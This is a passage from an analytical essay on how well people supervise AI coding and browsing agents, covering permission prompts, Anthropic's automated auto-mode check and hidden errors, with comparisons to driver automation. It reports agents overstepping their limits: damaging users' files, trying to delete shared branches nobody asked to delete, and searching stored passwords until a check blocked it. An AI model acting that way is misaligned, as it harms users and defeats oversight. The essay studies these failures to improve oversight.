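A prompt shows the command, which may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user was letting actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully may not know what they are approving.

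### From approving steps to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people keep supervising as they gain experience, but they move from approving steps to monitoring the work.

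That is plausible, but the two groups may differ in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have been more willing to hand over control from the start, just as the most prolific GitHub reviewers may always have been more lenient. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they already wanted.

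The rise in interruptions is even harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption can also replace a refusal. If a new user refuses a bad command at the prompt and an experienced user stops the agent halfway through the same command, each has corrected the agent once, but only the second correction counts as an interruption.

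The number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 turns, a user who interrupts nine turns could stop nine of those mistakes or none. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to go on alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, about three of their nine interruptions per 100 turns supply context or corrections.

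Even when users correct an agent, their reasons may have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but users who are good at noticing a wrong approach may not be as good at catching a mistaken deletion.

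Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the rise in interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be true, but the number of interruptions alone can't establish either. To test them, researchers would have to identify the turns that needed stopping and then count how many of those the users stopped.

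Monitoring is also more practical for some turns than for others. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and act. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought a motivated person could watch a source where little happens for no more than half an hour, although a Claude Code user can scroll back through what the agent did.

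### Yes to 97% of prompts, no to 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but said the high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. Someone who reads every prompt and someone who reads hardly any could have the same rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 of the 1,000, but the dangerous one may not be among them. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous one would approve 99.9%.

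The gap between prompts and plans also doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan covers a whole task, so it gives the user more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, and people who ask for a plan presumably want to review it. The 39% does show that these users don't approve everything. It also suggests that people may supervise better when they get fewer requests and each one describes a choice they understand.

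The settings people choose are better evidence that they find prompts tiresome. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Choosing to be asked less often is a deliberate form of reliance, which may be reasonable in an isolated test environment but reckless on a machine that can access the shop's customer records.

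### One dangerous command in each session

To test whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

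The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' review would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

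The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then their approval rate for dangerous commands, about 95%, was close to ordinary users' approval rate for all prompts. We would expect this if the testers had stopped basing their decisions on the content of the prompts. An approval would then be weak evidence that the tester had considered the command, just as a nudge of the wheel in the Tesla trial was weak evidence that the driver was watching the road. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved harmless commands or how long they spent on each prompt, either of which would be a better test.

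The decline explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early on. Some may have developed the habit of approving prompts while using other tools, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared. It also isn't certain that individual testers got worse. The dangerous command could appear after the fiftieth prompt only in sessions with many prompts, and the people in those sessions may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized where the command appeared.

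Even a real decline within a session would not be evidence of change over months. Fifty prompts might take an afternoon, and a night's sleep might restore the tester's attention. Researchers would have to test the same people again months later, which should be easier than in driving because agent users gain experience so quickly. In a separate report, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, while the nine drivers in the last Volvo group had a combined 26 analysed hours with Pilot Assist in a month.

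### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers had little reason to protect the environment they were working in. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably be more careful, just as some drivers on the Swedish test track might have braked sooner for a real car than for an inflatable one. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Having little at stake seems likely to have had the larger effect, so 13.6% is probably too low for developers at work.

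*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different figure from an experiment with different conditions. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, and blocked about 60% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a fairly harmless action that many people might welcome. Those 30 approvals were nearly a third of all the approvals counted as mistakes. Without that action, the group blocked 68%.

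Yan's participants had several advantages over the testers. They read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and had no task besides supervising. More than a third of the actions they saw were ones to refuse, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, so the prevalence effect would favour Yan's group. The two studies suggest that how often people catch a bad action depends heavily on how often one appears and how clearly the prompt describes it. They don't show that ordinary people supervise agents better than testers do.

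Anthropic's conclusion that its automated check beats typical manual approval doesn't depend on the 13.6% being exact. If developers caught clearly dangerous commands at three times that rate on their own projects, they would still catch only about 41%, less than half the check's rate.

However, the choice of commands probably favoured the automated check. Spotting a clearly dangerous command requires knowledge of commands, which software can have, but many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the copies on their own computer, and the agent tries to delete the shared ones too. A developer knows which branches they meant, but a tester doing an assigned task has no such intentions of their own, so the experiment removed one of the main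 advantages people have over an automated check.

The check did less well when the agent went further than the user wanted. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 such actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since changed the check, so it may now miss fewer. The 52 actions can't be used to compare the check with people, since some were included because an employee had refused them.

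A fair comparison also needs harmless commands, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August results don't include the number of harmless commands that the testers or the check refused. In the March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so its success probably isn't due to blocking nearly everything.

Anthropic published the August results to justify making auto mode the default, and says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company benefits if its agent can run longer without stopping, which is a reason to look closely at which measures it chose, but not to dismiss a gap as large as 13.6% against 89%.

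Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded each one. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, much as the Utah drivers drove the harder stretches by hand. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions from equal totals, the same percentages would mean about six serious cases under manual approval and ten under auto mode.

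### Habit and deadlines

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". These accounts are closer to the long-term decline that the tester experiment couldn't measure, though they rely on people's memories of how careful they used to be. Another interviewee, however, became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

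Other interviewees approved without reading because they were short of time. One said he had three hours to deliver something, so he decided to test the result and ship it without reading anything. His approvals would look the same in Anthropic's records as those of someone who had stopped caring and approved from habit. Fewer or clearer prompts might help that person, but they would help the interviewee with the deadline much less, since he would skip the code review as well.

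Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If the developer clicked through his last 50 prompts because he was in a hurry that week, a system that learned from those clicks could wrongly conclude that he doesn't mind the agent installing packages.

People seem to distinguish between requests. In the same survey, 77% said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were also more careful with sensitive files. About 21% often let the agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let it access the internet or connected tools that way. These priorities are sensible, but 21% is still a large share when the files can contain passwords and keys.

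People who reviewed an agent's code carefully were hardly more careful with permission prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer who reads every line of a pull request may feel he has supervised the agent thoroughly, but a command that sent customer data elsewhere would not appear there.

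Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of incidents they hear about and the number of prompts they approve.

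The same survey gives a reason to doubt that experienced users who approve fewer actions one by one make up for it by supervising in other ways. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. This doesn't refute Anthropic's idea that people shift from approving actions to monitoring, because Wu and colleagues compared different developers at one time and didn't relate autonomy to how often they interrupted the agent.

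### Letting a second model check

Other companies share Anthropic's view that requiring human approval for every action is failing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity calls approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

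Users could instead set rules in advance, but they may not want to commit themselves. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Yan can't say why, but perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already been careful.

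Anthropic instead had a second AI model do most of the checking. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026, and it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan. It works in three steps:

- **Ordinary actions run without a check.** These include reading files and editing most files in the working folder. The user's own rules also apply, except for very broad permissions such as "run any shell command".
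- **The second model reviews most other actions.** It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page can talk the model into approving something.
- **A blocked action goes back to the agent.** The agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

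When auto mode blocks an action, the user can still be left to decide what is safe. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a blog post for beginners, describes asking the agent to upload a draft to GitHub. The upload failed, and the agent tried to search the passwords stored on the computer to find out which account it was using. Auto mode blocked the search, and the agent then gave the user two commands to run by hand. The commands solved the problem, but the user had to decide whether they were safe to run.

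Auto mode is probably a large improvement for people who had been approving everything. In March, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully, because they replace their own judgement with a check that sometimes makes mistakes. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

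Auto mode also leaves the user responsible for whether the code is right. The second model checks for actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. An edit that makes the shop overcharge one customer in fifty is neither, and it would normally run without any check because it changes a file in the working folder. The user has to find that bug by reading the code or testing it.

His instructions also matter more than before, because the second model uses them to decide what he has authorised. If he tells the agent not to deploy anything until he has reviewed it, the model treats that as a reason to block a deployment. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it removes that message, the restriction can be lost. Anthropic advises people who need a firm guarantee to write a permanent rule.

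Auto mode now also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking questions, so it may ask the developer fewer of them. In its February study, Anthropic described an agent's stopping to ask for clarification as an important kind of oversight, and found that on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. With fewer questions, the developer may not discover a misunderstanding until he reads the finished pull request.

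Anthropic says that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode is the cause, it saves people from answering permission prompts and gives them more code to review. At one company that doubled its output, reviewers were already leaving no written comments on much of the code.

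## Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Supervisors learn how far to trust a system partly from the errors they see it make. Krikorian felt his car's failure at once, but an agent's errors can stay hidden for weeks, and some are never discovered.

### A car drifting out of its lane

Driving researchers call a failure "silent" if the car gives no warning, but the driver can often see such a failure easily. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend. Partway through each trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road without sounding an alarm. Drivers with no other task always took over before the car left its lane. Across all trials, including those with a distracting listening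 task, the car left the road only nine times.

Drivers took longer to respond to smaller errors. For every extra second before the car would leave the lane, they took over about 0.64 seconds later, so they still had more time to spare when the drift was gentle.

These drivers knew that failures were coming, so the experiment shows little about how someone would react after forty uneventful minutes on a motorway. Mole and colleagues predict many unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures. But a drifting car's error becomes easier to see the longer the driver waits.

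Some car errors are harder to see. A car that hasn't detected a stationary van drives normally until the moment it should have braked. But the driver can see the van, and the mistake becomes obvious within seconds. An error in a program that passes its tests may still be hidden after a hundred days.

### The refund that disappears

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find errors of this kind. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two.

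Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it in. The visibly failing code did not pass, and a comment pointed out the problem, but the code with silent defects passed. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

In one task, the code had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges by adding approved charges, ignoring cancelled ones and subtracting refunds. The agent's code also ignored refunds. The table uses invented amounts to show what three tests would find.

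| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Someone who ran only the first two tests would have good evidence that the code adds up charges and handles cancellations, but none about refunds. Only the third test exposes the error. A participant could also find it by reading the code, if they questioned the line that skips refunds.

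This was the easiest of the six defects, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In the hardest task, the code had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only 1 of 12 people fixed that.

### How 43 defects got through

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The other 43 got through in several ways.

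| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 cases, the participant did more checking than the task required. Most of the misses came from checks that could not have revealed the defect. Studies using data that show only whether a person reviewed something, such as the GitHub records, would count all of this checking as supervision.

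In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a full point higher on the one they fixed.

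Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the code, so these averages don't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. Unlike programming skill, experience with agents made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that people learn to supervise agents just by using them, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest effect. Daily use gives people plenty of practice in delegating, but they practise finding silent errors only if they notice some.

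The 39% applies to six planted defects in short exercises. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and seemed to need little effort, so developers might do better on their own code, as Anthropic's testers might have. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and the prevalence effect would make rarer defects easier to miss.

People also rely on passing tests outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, most of them at the researchers' own company, and found developers who treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it would have missed the error in the refund task.

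### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check the agent's next piece of work more closely, but that a single success may be enough to end this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. They call this evidence suggestive, since the 11 tasks came from only six people.

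Another reason for doubt is that the reported figures are inconsistent. The researchers report that participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round. That would be 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

The 9.1% is also too low to be explained by participants' extra care wearing off. In that case, detection should have fallen back only to about 39%, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure. The correct task may have given people false reassurance, or the six may have been unusually poor at finding defects. The researchers still found a gap after accounting for differences in task difficulty, but with so few people the true gap could easily be much smaller.

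A driving experiment gives the general idea some support. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 people in a simulator with Level 3 automation, which let them watch videos on a tablet while the car drove. For half of them, the car swerved into the next lane twice early in the roughly 15-minute drive, for about 20 seconds each time. Their trust fell after the first swerve, but it was rising again ten seconds after the second one ended and recovered fully during the drive. They also watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to the video, and by the end of the drive they were watching the road about as much as at the start.

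If a car has swerved twice, a few minutes of steady driving is very little evidence that it won't swerve again. The drivers' trust fell after the failure, as good calibration requires, but it seems to have recovered faster than the evidence justified. If even a swerve into another lane affects trust so briefly, a failed test is unlikely to keep a developer alert for long.

Seeing their hidden mistakes may have helped the programmers more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51.4%) after it. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (about 91% of cases), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases after the feedback, up from 31%.

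Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Seeing their results also showed participants what kind of study they were in. After failing a task they thought had gone well, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers at work get no such hint, and nobody grades their last three pull requests before they start the next one.

### Wrong bookings, prices and documents

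Errors in browsing and office work may stay hidden even longer, because most of this work has no automatic tests. A hotel booking for the wrong week looks like any other booking until the guest arrives. A wrong figure in a report may surface when a client queries it, and an email with the wrong attachment may never get a reply.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. An agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

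One task required two currency exchanges. The agent's plan put both in one step, but the system could perform only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. The result was wrong for everyone in the group that couldn't change anything. Yet 89% of that group trusted the plan, and 52% trusted the outcome after the agent carried it out. Editing the plan could prevent the error, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it ended up with the right result.

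In another task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants couldn't correct the agent's steps, 3% to 6% of the trips came out right. When they approved each step and could correct it, 22% to 23% did, so more than three-quarters still went wrong.

Overall, taking part in the planning or the execution did not make people's trust more accurate. People also spoiled some good plans. The agent set a series of alarms correctly 95% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when participants could edit its plan but not the steps that followed. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to have less accurate trust in the outcomes, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

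The study probably overstates how misplaced people's trust in the plans was, because it counted trusting any flawed plan as a mistake. In the credit card task, the agent worked from a flawed plan but still succeeded 78% of the time without help, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so its error rates reveal little about current agents. The finding that people failed to notice a missing transaction is probably less dated.

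*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The final total doesn't show whether a price was estimated, so a person has to go back through the agent's steps to find out.

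The researchers then designed a display to make such errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the third study, each person in a new group judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. They spotted errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they judged only slightly more answers correctly, 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

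The new display also seems to have made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence in these cases was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display, although the true difference could be close to zero. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the display ticked any requirement that the agent reported as met, even when the report was wrong.

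*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares errors that are easy to see with ones that aren't. Its 22 participants did some shopping and sign-up tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. Each website contained a trick. When a site added an unrequested item to the basket, 70% of people working alone avoided buying it, as did everyone supervising the agent. When a site put important information where people were unlikely to look, only 20% of those working alone and 33% of those supervising avoided the trick.

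Each of these percentages comes from about a dozen people or fewer. Supervision doesn't fully explain the basket result, because Operator had also avoided the extra item in an earlier test without supervision. The supervisors still missed most of the buried information and reported noticing fewer tricks than when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen.

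Long documents could be even harder to supervise. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds of editing, the leading models of the time had made scattered but severe errors that corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. Newer models may do better. The study had no human supervisors, so we don't know how many of these errors an editor would have caught, but someone who spot-checks a few paragraphs could easily choose ones without errors.

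These experiments are weak evidence about office work. The three with human supervisors had 248, 36 and 22 participants, and some people took part in two of the Magentic-UI studies. No session lasted more than about an hour. The experiments show that people miss hidden errors in an agent's work, but not whether they miss more after six months.

### Learning from errors nobody sees

Records of real conversations cover many more people, but they show only what users typed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no clear sign of a problem. Some of these users may have seen that the answer was bad and closed the window. Among failed conversations where the user wrote more than once, the figure was 50%.

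Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests. These models failed less often, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second finding is weak because each conversation ended with the model's answer, so no user had a chance to object.

Skilled users may have fewer hidden failures. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 22.1% of failures were invisible among the most fluent users, compared with 85.6% among the least fluent. But the most fluent users had failures in 64% of conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, so the gap per 100 conversations was smaller, at about 14 invisible failures compared with about 21. The most fluent users were also more inclined to challenge the AI, which exposes problems. A developer could do this by asking the agent what happens to a refund, rather than whether the code is correct.

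Without such a habit, a supervisor can draw the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose an agent makes a silent error in 10 of every 100 tasks. At first, its user catches four in every 100, about the same proportion as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and concludes that the agent fails 4% of the time. That seems good, so he checks less carefully and catches two in the next 100. The agent's failure rate now appears to have halved, although only his checking has changed. A driver who relaxes has some protection from this mistake, because she will notice a large enough drift even if she isn't looking for it.

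Errors that surface later can correct the user's impression of the agent, but only if he can trace them to it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people dealt with an agent's errors by reading its history from start to finish. That is feasible for a single booking. But if a customer complains about a missing refund after six weeks, a developer who gives the agent ten tasks a day has about 300 tasks to search through. He may blame something else instead.

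He could learn more by picking a few finished tasks at random, including ones that look fine, and having someone examine them thoroughly. If the agent fails on 10% of tasks, a perfect check of 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. If the checker does only as well as the average participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the chance falls to about 55%. He could then find nothing wrong in 20 tasks and trust the agent more than before.

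## When an update changes the car or the model

If an agent has done 300 tasks for a developer without a failure, that record is evidence about the version that did them. If an update changes nothing that matters to his work, the 300 tasks still rule out a failure rate above about 1%. If it changes everything that matters, only tasks done by the new version count, and 20 without a failure rule out only rates above about 14%. Most updates are probably much closer to the first case, but he can't tell how close from his own record.

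Frequent updates also limit how much he can learn about one version. If a new version came out every six weeks, he would record only about 300 tasks on each at ten tasks a day. He would never reach the 1,440 clean tasks he needed before his own evidence could justify no longer checking for the discount bug.

### A better system and a worse team

An update can make a system more accurate and still let more failures through. Suppose all of the old version's failures were in payment code. The developer checks that code carefully, catches 80% of the failures there, and merges everything else unread. The table shows invented results for 100 tasks with each version.

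| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in payment code | 10 | 2 |
| Failures in other code | 0 | 4 |
| All failures | 10 | 6 |
| Failures that get through | 2 | 4.4 |

The new version fails 40% less often, but more than twice as many failures go undetected, because most of them are now in code he had good reason to trust.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with paid online workers in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their game, an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could profit only by learning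 which kinds of boxes Marvin misjudged, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 boxes, some workers got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time, up from 80%. They scored higher than they would have with the old Marvin if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but lower if it did. The payoffs help explain the lower scores, because five more correct answers per 100 boxes are worth at most 20 cents, while accepting two wrong answers costs 32 cents.

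Scores stabilized again as workers learned the new pattern. But the workers saw the result of every box immediately, and a developer who hears about an overcharging bug after six weeks would relearn much more slowly. The researchers also set a high penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes work. With a lower penalty, the more accurate Marvin might have helped even the workers who misjudged it.

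Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new one also gets right. In the developer's example, if the old version also failed on the two remaining payment tasks, the score is 86 out of 90, or 96%. The score is high even though all four new failures are in code he doesn't check. The researchers therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, which requires no new errors in the cases where that person trusts the system.

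Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure either kind. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised the scores, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, and the gains varied widely between users.

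These models gave one answer per case, whereas an agent can fix a bug in several acceptable ways. Suppliers could still run the old and new versions on the same tasks and publish a list of the kinds of task that only the new version fails, which users can't learn from an average score.

### Tesla drivers and each new release

Some Tesla drivers test the car again after every update. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 103 Tesla users in the first half of 2022, when Full Self-Driving was still a beta version. One user drove with Full Self-Driving almost only on planned routes, to compare each version with the last. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), based on the same interviews, quotes a driver who tried each update on the same stretches of road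 and waited for the next release if the car did something really bad there a few times.

Using the same road makes the comparison fairer, but a few drives will reveal only common faults. Five trouble-free runs of a test route are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% per run. Runs on that route also can't reveal errors that the update has moved to other roads.

Drivers say updates have both raised and lowered their trust. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a driver with more than three years' experience said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again". In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) quote one of the 2022 interviewees, who remembered early automatic lane changes cutting people off but now considered the system's lane changes about as safe as their own.

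In the 2022 interviews, 46 people described becoming complacent with standard Autopilot, and none did with the beta system. Regular updates may have kept beta drivers alert, but the difference could also be due entirely to the system's mistakes and drivers' shorter experience with it. The beta system made far more visible mistakes, and one driver reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. People had used it for only eight months on average, compared with 27 for Autopilot.

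These drivers were also unusually interested in the software. The researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, and several used the beta mainly to test it. An ordinary owner may install an update overnight and drive to work as usual, without testing what changed.

None of these studies measured the same drivers' trust before and after an update, and no field trial seems to have done so. The Volvo trial compared software versions, but with different drivers for each. The accounts from Tesla drivers are good evidence that some people reconsider their trust after an update, but not of how many do or how much their trust changes.

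Complaints are also a poor measure of danger. Some drivers blamed Tesla's switch from radar to cameras for phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no apparent reason. One stopped using the automation for about a month after the car suddenly slowed from 80 mph to about 40. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Avoiding the system may still have been reasonable, since the driver could not have known what the regulator would conclude four years later.

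### A recall by software update

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars and tried to fix them with a software update that mainly changed how the cars supervised their drivers.

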